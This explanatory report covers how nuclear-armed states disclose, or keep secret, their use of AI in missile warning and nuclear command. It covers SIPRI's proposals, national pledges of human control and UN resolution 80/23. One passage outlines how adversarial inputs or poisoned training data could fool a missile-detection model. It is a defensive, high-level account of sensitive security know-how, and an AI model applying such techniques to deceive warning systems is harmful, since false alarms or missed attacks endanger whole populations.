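# Transparency by nuclear-armed states on AI in early warning and nuclear command

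## What would nuclear-armed states disclose, and why?

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The first five, known as the P5, are the only ones that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020), a report from the independent Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), proposes that nuclear-armed states tell one another, and the public, how they use artificial intelligence (AI) in their nuclear forces and what limits they put on it. Such openness is a confidence-building measure (CBM), a step, usually voluntary and not legally binding, that reduces mistrust between states. Giving notice of military exercises is an older example.

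*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles for potential use. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on ballistic missiles at high operational alert. Nearly all of those were Russian or American, so the pressure to decide within minutes falls mainly on those two governments.

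### From missile warning to launch order

Early warning consists of the satellites, radars, software and analysts that detect a missile attack and report it to leaders. It supplies information to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the people, procedures and systems that leaders use to learn what is happening, make decisions and give orders about nuclear weapons. Public sources describe the American system best. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, some estimates put US NC3 at 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems.

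News of an attack would reach the president in roughly this order. Infrared satellites in high orbits detect the intense heat of a rising missile, and ground radars later pick up the missile and track it. According to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), software automatically raises an alert once the data cross preset thresholds, though in the United States at least two independent sensor systems must have detected the threat. The alert travels over secure channels to command centres such as the National Military Command Center, where senior officials check it against other sources. Decision-support software calculates each missile's path, its likely point of impact and the time left.

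According to the Congressional Research Service, the president then joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defense and other advisers and hears the options for a response. Only the president can order a launch. If the president gives the order, staff turn it into an authenticated message and send it to bombers, missile silos and submarines. Submarines can receive it underwater because very-low-frequency radio penetrates the sea to some depth. Aircraft can relay the order if an attack has destroyed the ground stations.

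All of this has to happen within a missile's flight time. The Japan Times (2017) put that at 30 minutes or less for missiles from Russia, and reported that Bruce Blair, a Princeton specialist and former launch control officer, believed a president would have at most 10 minutes to decide. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites analysts' estimates of less than 10 minutes. In some crises, however, leaders would have days or weeks, as retired US general Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Other states also do not copy the American model. India and Pakistan place authority in collective bodies, and China, according to Kristensen and Korda, is still developing an early-warning system.

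### Where AI could enter

The United States and the Soviet Union turned to automation in this chain in the 1960s. The newer development is machine learning, in which engineers train software on data instead of writing out its rules.

Machine learning could reduce false alarms from early-warning sensors. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile, so that operators can discard false tracks. Other programs could compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect when a sensor begins to give odd readings. Agahi cautions that software may lack the grasp of political and military context needed to judge whether a detected launch is an attack.

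In the command centre, AI could merge satellite, radar and intelligence data into one picture, separate warheads from decoys and suggest courses of action. Saltini and colleagues expect its main roles to be warning and decision support, with a secondary role in targeting, where software would keep updating the target list as new intelligence arrived.

Boulanin and colleagues expected less change in command and control itself. They argued that it was already heavily automated, that conventional rule-based programs could automate it further, and that machine learning was too unpredictable for such a dangerous job. They saw room for AI in peripheral tasks: defending networks against cyberattack, managing forces, and flying long-endurance drones that could relay messages if satellites failed. Six years later, Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that AI contributes to the development and operation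 of many NC3 systems. Because of secrecy, they can do little more than assume that it does so mainly in support work such as predictive maintenance and training simulators. Shanahan worries about systems outside NC3. An intelligence assessment that analysts wrote with the help of a language model could influence a leader's view of a crisis without the leader knowing.

A delivery system is the missile, aircraft, submarine or drone that carries a nuclear weapon to its target. Ballistic missiles already steer themselves after launch. Machine learning could help other weapons navigate with less human guidance and withstand jamming. Several countries are exploring its use to control hypersonic vehicles, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound. Autonomy matters most under water, because operators cannot control a vehicle remotely at great depths and distances. Russia's Poseidon,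 a nuclear-powered drone with a reported range of 10,000 kilometres, therefore has to run by itself.

### The Petrov false alarm

Human control is the requirement that people, not machines, decide whether to use nuclear weapons. States differ on which steps before that decision it covers, and the outcome of the best-known false alarm of the Cold War depended on one of those steps.

At about half past midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported five missiles approaching from the United States. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was supervising the system, had minutes to respond. He and his team cross-checked the intelligence but could not establish whether the alarm was real. Petrov reported it to his superiors as false anyway, because he knew the system's technical weaknesses and it made no sense to him that anyone would start a war with five missiles.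 The alarm was later found to be a satellite error.

In SIPRI's workshops, experts disagreed about how such a night would go if a machine-learning system replaced Oko. Some expected operators to check the new system less because it would detect missiles better. Researchers call this over-trust in machines automation bias. A Russian expert was less worried. He said Petrov incidents "actually happen all the time" and that states with weapons on alert guard against them by cross-checking several systems before anyone authorises a launch. Others answered that an insecure state might lack the resources or the will to do that. Much of this dispute depends on facts such as how many independent sensors a state requires and who checks them, and governments do not disclose most of them.

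### What SIPRI proposed

The workshops were part of a two-year project on machine learning, autonomy and strategic stability, with funding from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation. SIPRI held one in Sweden on Euro-Atlantic relations, one in China on East Asia, one in Sri Lanka on South Asia, and one in New York that brought the regions together. AI specialists, scholars and arms-control practitioners took part, and the project included people from every nuclear-armed state except North Korea. Three volumes of their essays came out first.

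Vincent Boulanin, Lora Saalman, Petr Topychkanov, Fei Su and Moa Peldán Carlsson then wrote the final study, for which they also searched official sources on military AI in eight of the nine states. They left out Israel, which neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. They found many statements of national ambition but very little about nuclear forces. In SIPRI's press release for the study, *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*, Boulanin said that nuclear-armed states had not been transparent about the role of AI in their nuclear forces.

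The five authors propose voluntary transparency measures, which a state could take alone or after talks with others. The measures fall into three groups: AI in general, military AI, and AI in nuclear forces.

A government would publish its national strategy on AI in general, or write one if it had none. It would also publish its guidance on testing AI systems and protecting them from cyberattack.

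On military AI, each government would disclose its strategies, policies and doctrines on how it intends to use the technology and how it intends not to. Boulanin and colleagues offer as a model the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, which includes design and procurement measures to guard against loss of control. Each government would also name a contact point for military AI policy, because responsibility is often spread across ministries and foreign officials struggle to find the right person. It would also give general information about its military AI research, as the Pentagon's research agency DARPA does on its website.

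On nuclear forces, a state could offer the following:

- information on how AI fits into its plans for modernising its nuclear forces;
- the procedures it has, or intends to put in place, to limit AI-related risks;
- an account of how it keeps human control over the use of AI in early warning;
- a guarantee that it has not fully automated launch decisions;
- notice of harmless activities involving AI systems that others could mistake for threats, such as military exercises, operational tests and peaceful exploration of the seabed.

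The paper does not specify how detailed any of this should be. It gives human control in early warning as one example of a procedure that limits risk. Another could be a fail-safe review, in which a state examines its own nuclear systems for ways they could fail or be used by mistake or without authority. The US Congress ordered one in its defence act for fiscal year 2022.

The guarantee about launch decisions is declaratory policy, a state's public statements about how it would or would not use its weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on a similar guarantee in November 2024. The promise is narrow, because a government could keep it even if software ranked every option the leader saw.

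Delivery systems are not a separate disclosure item and are covered only under modernisation plans. A state that intended to field an autonomous nuclear-armed drone would therefore disclose it there, if at all. A promise about launch decisions would not cover what the drone did after launch.

A scenario from the workshops illustrates why states might give notice of harmless activities. Sensors near the Russian naval base at Murmansk detect an unknown underwater object that could be a submarine or an autonomous torpedo. Russia puts naval and air forces on high alert. American systems detect the change, and US forces go on high alert too. The object is a drone belonging to a non-nuclear US ally, which has lost control of it and has not told Washington. Advance notice of the drone's voyage might have prevented the first alert.

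### Why hidden software could raise the danger

The case for these measures is that states may misperceive each other's use of AI. Satellites can photograph a missile silo or a bomber, but they cannot photograph AI, because it is software. Boulanin and colleagues note that an opponent cannot tell whether an air defence system runs on rules written by programmers or on an algorithm produced by machine learning unless the owner discloses it. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look the same from outside. AI also has so many uses that a rival's heavy spending on it reveals little about what the money is for, and officials may misunderstand what the technology can do.

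A government in that position may assume the worst. It has most reason to fear for its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Strategic stability is a condition in which no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up its nuclear forces. It depends on each side's confidence that it could still strike back, and a state can lose that confidence even when its capability is intact.

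Missile submarines, for example, are the hardest nuclear weapons to find, but some scholars and practitioners believe that large numbers of cheap autonomous vessels could one day track them. Naval warfare experts are extremely sceptical, because seawater mutes and distorts the signals that sensors need. Drones could still monitor the narrow passages that submarines use to reach the open ocean, which matters to China, France, India and the United Kingdom because their fleets are small. A Chinese planner who does not know how good American underwater drones are cannot safely assume that the sceptics are right.

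An insecure state might respond in five ways, according to SIPRI. It might join a race for AI capability and lower its safety standards to keep up. It might build more or newer nuclear weapons, or give up a reassuring doctrine, such as the Chinese and Indian pledges not to use nuclear weapons first. It might also raise the alert status of its forces, which would leave leaders less time in a crisis, or automate its launch policy to make retaliation look certain. Workshop participants thought the last two were unlikely. In their view, worry about AI was unlikely to make a state raise its alert status unless relations were already deteriorating badly, and nuclear-armed states generally agreed that giving up human control of a launch would be morally wrong.

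The belief that a rival plans to build its future forces around AI could be enough to provoke any of these reactions, even before a working system exists. The 2020 paper predicted that the latest advances would take many years, if not decades, to become military capabilities. The missile-tracking software that Agahi describes suggests that this forecast was too slow, but the argument about belief doesn't depend on it. Shanahan likewise argued in 2025 that the mere perception that a state is bringing AI into nuclear command, or is thinking of reducing human oversight, could be destabilising.

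The evidence for this mechanism is thin and relies mostly on analogy. Boulanin and colleagues point to how states have reacted to missile defence programmes. They also cite a study according to which Russia intends to offset American dominance in conventional warfare with a wide array of nuclear weapons. They call their own AI scenarios speculative.

If the mechanism is real, it explains why a proposal about nuclear risk also covers military AI and even national AI strategies. Drones that might follow a submarine carry no nuclear weapons and may be funded from an ordinary naval research budget, so a state that disclosed only its nuclear uses of AI would not ease a rival's fear of them. Openness also eases only mistaken fears, and a truthful account of drones that really could track submarines would make matters worse. The rival must also believe what it is told, which is hard to achieve when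 checking would mean inspecting code.

Transparency is one of the study's four recommendations. The study also recommends that governments and outside experts reach a realistic, shared picture of the risks. It recommends that nuclear-armed states work together on problems such as AI safety and on uses of AI that benefit everyone, and that they discuss concrete limits on AI in nuclear forces, perhaps including a ban on fully automated command and control. States could pursue the four in sequence or in parallel. The authors preferred this step-by-step approach because, in their view, the political conditions for arms-control talks had worsened dramatically, and a government can publish a strategy or a doctrine without waiting for talks.

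They also found it hard to imagine, in the circumstances of 2020, that AI alone could trigger the use of nuclear weapons. They thought geopolitical tension, lack of communication and poor signalling of intentions would matter as much or more. Disclosure does little about the tension, but it is a form of communication and signalling, so it could be worth having even if AI proves less dangerous than they feared.

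## What have the nuclear-armed states said so far?

In 2020 Boulanin and colleagues found very little in official sources about AI in nuclear forces. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states have since publicly accepted, in some form, that a human should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They have disclosed much less about AI in early warning, in the rest of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), or in delivery systems.

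The table separates the two kinds of information. Its last column shows each state's vote on UN General Assembly resolution 80/23 of December 2025, which urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies on human control.

| State | The launch decision | AI in early warning, other NC3 and delivery systems | Resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Human control, including over actions that inform the decision | General aims and some contracts | Against |
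| United Kingdom | Same pledge | Political control holds whatever AI it uses | Against |
| France | Same pledge | Little beyond the shared pledge | Against |
| China | Human control over the decision itself | No official account known | Abstained |
| Russia | Decision belongs to the president; no known pledge about AI | Calls the subject extremely sensitive | Against |
| India | Humans would take the decision | AI could improve NC3 | Abstained |
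| Pakistan | Supports human control as a principle for all | Warns of risks; silent on its own systems | Abstained |
| Israel | No known statement | No known statement | Against |
| North Korea | A law provides for "automatic" retaliation in one case | No known statement | Against |

### The United States, the United Kingdom and France

In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the main public statement of US nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The promise covers actions that inform the decision, so it extends to early warning and presumably to the work of an officer in Petrov's position. But the review does not list which actions are critical, so outsiders cannot tell whether an operator must approve every track that software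 discards as false.

The United States, Britain and France had adopted almost the same wording in July 2022, in a working paper on responsible practices for the NPT review conference. The State Department also included it in the first version of a declaration on military AI in February 2023, but dropped it from the version that other governments joined in November. The British defence ministry also promised in its 2022 AI strategy that human political control of nuclear weapons would continue at all times, regardless of any use of AI in strategic systems. This promise leaves open whether such systems already contain AI, and where.

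Congress made it US policy, in the defence act for fiscal year 2025, that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. The act is narrower than the 2022 review on early warning because it does not expressly protect the human role in informing the president.

The Trump administration has stood by the promise, at least publicly. On 31 October 2025, a French diplomat, speaking for France, the United Kingdom and the United States, repeated their commitment to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use (France, *Explanation of vote*, 2025).

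American officials have said the most about what they want AI to do. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions itself. Such remarks, and contracts like the one for Northrop Grumman's missile-tracking software, give rivals a rough idea of American aims but do not show which systems are in service or what happens when an operator disagrees with one.

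### China

In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, said that Washington would welcome the same pledge from China and Russia, as GZERO Media reported in *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. That September, at a summit in Seoul on responsible military AI, 60 of the roughly 100 countries present endorsed a non-binding document on keeping nuclear weapons under human control, but China did not, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024).

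Two months later, on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was Beijing's first such statement to mention nuclear weapons and AI together, but it does not cover the actions that inform the decision, which both the Seoul document and the Western pledge include. China has therefore promised less than the United States about early warning.

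China's November 2025 white paper on arms control calls for human control over military AI in general. This call is broader than the nuclear pledge, and so less specific.

China has also objected to common standards for nuclear openness. On 30 October 2025 a Chinese diplomat told the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, that each state should decide for itself what to disclose because states differ in the size of their forces, their policies and their security environment. The remarks, in the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), concerned a Japanese resolution on disarmament rather than AI, but the same reasoning would apply to SIPRI's list. SIPRI proposed only voluntary disclosure, which this reasoning does not rule out.

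### The Trump–Xi talks in Shenzhen

Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip (The News International, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026).

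Bessent's version covers far more than the 2024 statement, since it applies to every military decision. But its requirement is weaker, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it, for instance by confirming a target that software has chosen. Bessent also did not mention nuclear weapons in the remarks those outlets reported.

The status of the agreement is uncertain too. Neither government has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. For nuclear weapons, the 2024 sentence remains the firmer commitment because both governments agreed on its wording.

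### Russia

Under Russia's published nuclear doctrine, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Dean invited Russia to state that AI will never make that decision, but it is not known to have done so.

A guarantee against fully automated launch would be especially informative from Russia. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if a first strike killed the leadership, and in 2011 the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, Sergei Karakaev, confirmed that it was still in service. It is not publicly known how much of Perimeter works without people. A Russian guarantee would therefore address a known system, whereas few people suspect that Britain has a similar one.

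Russian specialists discuss AI more freely than their diplomats do. Alice Saltini examined how the P5 see AI in NC3 for the European Leadership Network, a think tank in London. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from the Observer Research Foundation in India, reproduces Saltini's comparison of American, Chinese and Russian discussion:

- On early warning, American sources describe a need for better integrated warning and attack assessment. Chinese sources stress improving strategic early warning, and Russian ones expect AI to detect threats quickly and predict damage.
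- On command and control, American sources want decision-support technology that makes NC3 more resilient. Chinese sources treat command and decision-making as major areas for AI in defence. Russian sources describe AI already supporting day-to-day decisions and the management of combat operations, and see a use for it in planning retaliation.
- On targeting, all three see AI as a way to improve performance. Chinese sources include missile guidance, which brings in delivery systems.

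This material shows foreign analysts what specialists in each country hope for. It is a poor substitute for disclosure, because an article about what AI might do for early warning does not commit a government to anything or show what it has deployed. The Russian references to current use are the most concrete, and they concern decision support. Saltini's comparison suggests that the three countries want many of the same things from AI, though Chinese experts have warned against relying on it too much.

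### India and Pakistan

India gave its position in one sentence on 3 November 2025, while explaining its vote on resolution 80/23. Its representative said that humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). The representative added that AI could help enhance NC3 and that governments should not stigmatise a whole technology, but did not say whether India had a particular use in mind.

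A month earlier, India had described to the committee its framework for trustworthy AI, covering reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy. India also called human judgement and oversight essential in military uses. Commentators at ORF see little sign that India will automate its NC3 in the short to medium term, because politicians keep tight control of its nuclear weapons and its military AI industry is young. India has not confirmed this outside judgement.

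Pakistan set out its position at greater length in a 2025 submission to the UN, supporting human control over decisions on nuclear use and urging all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. It warned that faulty or manipulated early-warning systems could start a conflict, and that AI-assisted surveillance might tempt a state to strike its rival's nuclear forces first. Pakistan proposed that the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's negotiating forum in Geneva, work on a commitment to human control and a ban on using AI to attack nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems or manipulate data.

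Pakistan also made a proposal similar to SIPRI's. Governments would voluntarily give the UN information about military AI, and the UN would keep a catalogue of capabilities and risks. A formal register might follow. But the submission does not describe any Pakistani early-warning, command or delivery system, so it gives no example of the information Pakistan wants others to share.

Pakistan's officials have mostly directed their warnings at India. Defence minister Khawaja Asif told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that AI-driven command and control posed a grave danger. He also said that one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions and fast cruise missiles against another during that May's four-day conflict, according to Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter*. He described the missiles as dual-capable, meaning they can carry conventional or nuclear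 warheads. Information about autonomy in delivery systems would be most useful for such weapons, but neither India nor Pakistan has offered any.

### Israel and North Korea

Israel refuses to confirm that it has nuclear weapons, so it is almost impossible for it to make a pledge about how it would launch them. Its diplomats explained several of their votes on nuclear resolutions in autumn 2025, but they did not discuss AI in the committee's meetings of 30 October and 3 November.

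North Korea's delegate likewise used the 30 October meeting to defend the country's right to nuclear weapons and did not mention AI. A North Korean law adopted in 2022 gives Kim Jong Un command of all nuclear forces and provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. "Automatically" may refer to orders that officers would carry out without further instruction, and the law does not mention software. Still, this provision is the closest any nuclear-armed state's public doctrine comes to the automated retaliation that SIPRI's workshop participants thought unlikely.

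### Resolution 80/23

Mexico drafted the resolution after consultations that began in July 2025. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes it as the General Assembly's first attempt to deal with AI in NC3. The First Committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, and the full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9. There were 44 abstentions in each vote. The resolution is not legally binding.

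The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) urges nuclear-weapon states that have not done so to adopt and publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control over nuclear command, control and communications systems that contain AI (operative paragraph 2). The policies should also state that these systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The Assembly then asks states to inform relevant forums about these measures and how they implement them, voluntarily and without prejudice to national security.

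The United States, the United Kingdom and France have already affirmed human control, but the word "operationalizing" means they would also have to explain how their procedures achieve it to satisfy the whole paragraph. They would still not have to disclose anything about modernisation plans or autonomous delivery systems, or give advance notice of tests, all of which SIPRI's proposal would cover at least in part.

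The other paragraphs demand that humans keep control of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), call for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and put the subject on the Assembly's provisional agenda for 2026.

No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. Six voted against, joined by Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Their explanations differ:

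- The United States, the United Kingdom and France objected that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. It does mention benefits, but only for disarmament, such as better verification.
- Russia called the resolution premature, because states had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means. It also opposed separating nuclear AI from wider questions of strategic stability, and wanted states with nuclear weapons to lead the discussion.
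- India also cited the lack of common concepts, along with its view that AI could improve NC3.
- Pakistan argued that the text overlooked risks outside NC3 and differences in how states manage these systems and disclose information about them, according to Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. They report that China's reasoning resembled that of the other nuclear-weapon states.

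Mennesson and Harjani suspect that the nuclear-weapon states also wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their behaviour. The Western position fits that reading. The resolution's preamble takes note of the three governments' own pledge, and they repeated that pledge when explaining why they could not support the resolution. They may have been less worried about the principle than about a standing request to show how they apply it. None of them said so, however, and their stated complaint about balance was not confined to nuclear powers. Japan abstained for much the same reason, and Switzerland, which voted in favour, thought the text should have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war.

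The United States had also hardened its position on military AI in general. In the same session, it voted against a broader resolution on the subject, having supported a similar one in 2024. Klare reports that American diplomats said the resolution risked leading to a global governance regime with centralised control over the technology. Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against this resolution as well.

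States without nuclear weapons have continued to raise the issue. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons ended a conference in New York with an appeal to keep nuclear weapons under human control because of the risks from AI. The nuclear powers did not attend, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026). The treaty's parties reject nuclear weapons altogether, so their appeal has little influence on governments that have refused to join the treaty.

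### Which of SIPRI's items have states met?

Of the requests made to them, states have come closest to meeting the one for a guarantee that they have not fully automated launch decisions. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and China have committed to human control in agreed texts, and India has done so in a sentence at the UN. Pakistan has endorsed the principle but has not explicitly said that its own forces follow it. Russia, Israel and North Korea have given no known guarantee about AI. The commitments are statements of intent, whereas SIPRI had in mind a factual assurance about existing systems, although it would be odd for a state to promise human control while running an automatic launcher.

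The United States and the United Kingdom have published general strategies for military AI, and the Pentagon updated its directive on autonomy in weapon systems in 2023. India's framework for trustworthy AI partly meets the request for guidance on testing and safety. These documents help outsiders understand how ministries think about AI, but they do not show whether the ministries apply the same rules to nuclear forces.

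The nuclear-armed states have said almost nothing about the more detailed nuclear items. The three Western governments have promised human involvement in the actions that inform a decision, which relates to early warning, but no nuclear-armed state is known to have explained how its operators keep control of AI there. None is known to have published an account of how AI fits into its nuclear modernisation as a whole, though American contracts reveal some details.

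No nuclear-armed state appears to give advance notice of harmless activities involving AI. This might be the easiest measure to start with, since a government can announce that it will test an underwater drone without revealing how the drone works. The new US–China channel for AI incidents could carry such notices if the two governments agreed to use it before an incident as well as after one.

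## What must stay secret, and what could be published?

Governments have disclosed very little about AI in early warning, partly for good military reasons. An enemy that knew exactly how a warning system worked could try to fool or blind it. But most of these reasons apply to technical details, whereas SIPRI mainly asked for policies, procedures and limits.

### Fooling a warning system

An attacker who obtained a trained missile-detection model could run it privately and alter a signal repeatedly until the model misread it. This technique, called an adversarial attack, might yield a decoy that sets off a false alarm, or a way to make a real missile look harmless. Partly because of this weakness, Boulanin and colleagues wanted states to keep machine learning out of the most critical nuclear systems until engineers could test it reliably. Attackers could also target training data, such as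 recordings of the heat from past launches. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a later SIPRI study, warns that corrupted data could skew a system's output and lead to dangerous decisions, because people cannot easily see how the software reached its result.

A missile-detection model could be what *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) calls a clandestine capability, one that may stop working once the opponent understands it. The American ability to track Soviet missile submarines was a Cold War example. The United States became very good at this in the 1960s and kept it secret, fearing that the Soviets would make their boats quieter. A spy ring revealed the secret, the Soviets responded, and the United States needed years to recover part of the ability.

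A rule that an officer must check every alert is different, because an enemy cannot defeat it just by knowing about it. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, makes a similar distinction for weapons. A navy can show that its missile can hit ships at a certain distance while hiding the technical data that would help an enemy stop it.

### Weakness, strength and ambiguity

Disclosure can also expose weakness. Between the world wars, Britain resisted arms inspections partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that France would stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it. A nuclear-armed state that admitted its software often missed launches from one direction would run a greater risk, since an opponent might see a chance to strike first. This is a sound reason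 to keep performance figures secret, but not the rules that operators follow.

Revealing strength may instead alarm a rival. Radars that track incoming missiles can also guide missile defences, so announcing much better tracking could make a rival fear for its second-strike capability. Secrecy might prevent that reaction for years, as it did with the submarines, but it might also lead the rival to assume the worst, which is SIPRI's argument about misperception. A state can reduce both risks by publishing what its software is for but not how well it performs.

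States with small arsenals may depend on keeping rivals unsure how many of their weapons would survive an attack and how quickly they could respond. China is still developing an early-warning system, so even a factual account of its software might reveal how far the work has progressed. It could avoid this by instead publishing rules for any system it might deploy, now or later.

Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, but it could publish general rules on AI in missile warning without acknowledging them, because it also faces conventional missiles. Other governments would have to guess whether the rules covered nuclear forces, so they would learn less than from another nuclear-armed state's declaration.

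### The trade-off between transparency and security

The British case comes from *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), which is about why two rivals rarely agree not to arm, even though doing so could often save them money and inspections could catch cheating. The paper argues that this is because inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying.

They build a model in which state B promises not to arm and state A watches. Let τ be the probability that A detects cheating in a given period. B will keep its promise only if τ reaches some minimum, τ_min, which is higher if B could arm quickly or would gain a lot by doing so. But as B opens up, A also learns things that would help it in a war or an arms race. Beyond some maximum, τ_max, A would do better to exploit that knowledge than to keep the bargain, so B refuses to open further. If A's own spies and satellites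 cannot reach the minimum, a deal requires

τ_min ≤ τ ≤ τ_max.

When the minimum is above the maximum, no deal is possible, even though both sides would save money by having one.

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three settings. In the interwar years, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily count, but not aircraft or armies, which would have required inspections. During the Cold War, Washington first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty instead relied on narrower inspections. At a Soviet missile plant, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

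Iraq is the most instructive case of how secrecy can protect a regime while convincing its enemy of something false. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that ran his personal security. Saddam had reason to fear inspections, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and the United States was trying to overthrow him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would have been avoided without this trade-off between transparency and security, which is a strong claim about a war with several causes.

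The arms races in the three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off clearly matters. It is less certain how many failed negotiations it explains, since it was one obstacle among several. The theory also concerns limits that someone must monitor. A voluntary declaration sets no such limit, so it doesn't have to reach τ_min, the minimum transparency that monitoring requires. It can therefore reveal much less, though it will also reassure a rival less.

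Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be severe when other secrets are "colocated" with what a state reveals. Warning software is an extreme case, because its code and data reflect what the sensors can see. A written procedure has far fewer secrets attached to it.

Green and Long offer a more practical test, in which a government asks whether a capability is unique and whether the opponent could easily counter it. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear forces. It kept the programme secret, apparently because the Soviets could have fixed the flaws in their systems fairly easily. But in 1983 it published intercepted Soviet radio traffic to prove that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. Other sources could replace the intercepts,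 and Soviet air defence was slow to change its procedures.

Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that long peacetime rivalries make revealing capabilities more attractive than earlier scholars believed. According to the summary, their main evidence is an extended case study of Cold War anti-submarine warfare. One case is a narrow basis for a general theory, and the states in it revealed capabilities to impress an opponent, whereas a declaration on AI is meant to calm one. The question about cheap countermeasures still applies.

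### Drafting a declaration on missile warning

A nuclear-armed state that adds machine learning to its missile-warning satellites and radars can publish each fact about the system, share it privately with rivals or keep it secret. A private channel keeps information from terrorists, third countries and the press. But the rival receiving it is also the most likely attacker, so the state should not use the channel to share anything that would help the rival deceive the system.

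**Whether the system uses AI.** A state can publish this fact along with the software's purpose, for example that it sorts tracks and never recommends a launch. An attacker gains little from knowing that the system uses AI, which it would probably assume anyway. Agahi, for instance, openly describes existing American early-warning systems as semi-automated. A rival learns more if the declaration also states the purpose. The declaration should also mention AI in the intelligence that leaders read alongside an alert. Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, considers this use potentially more dangerous than giving AI authority over weapons.

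**Who must confirm an alert.** If the state discloses that officers must confirm an alert, a rival learns that software cannot send an alarm to the leadership on its own. The state should publish the officers' role but keep their names, locations and communication channels secret, because an attacker could use these details to bribe, impersonate or kill them. It should also say whether the officers can see the original sensor data and overrule the software. Boulanin and colleagues warn that a person's presence is not enough, citing the American Patriot air defence system, which hit friendly forces in Iraq in 2003 despite having human supervisors. The state should address tracks that the software discards separately, because a rule about confirming alerts does not cover them.

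**Whether independent sensors must agree.** A rival would be reassured to know that they must, as some invented figures show. If satellites register 10,000 heat sources a year and the software mistakes one in 1,000 for a missile, operators face ten false alarms a year. If a radar must also agree, and its errors are independent and equally rare, a false alarm passes both checks about once a century. The calculation fails if both programs learned from the same data and so make the same mistakes. Boulanin and colleagues therefore recommend using different types of sensor, and algorithms trained on different data sets.

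The state can publish its requirement that two sensors agree, since an attacker would mostly learn that a deception must fool both. It should keep secret the exact thresholds and the procedure for when one sensor is out of action. If the procedure is to wait, publishing it would show an attacker that destroying a radar could delay a response. If the procedure is to act on the remaining sensor alone, publishing it would give the rival a new reason to worry.

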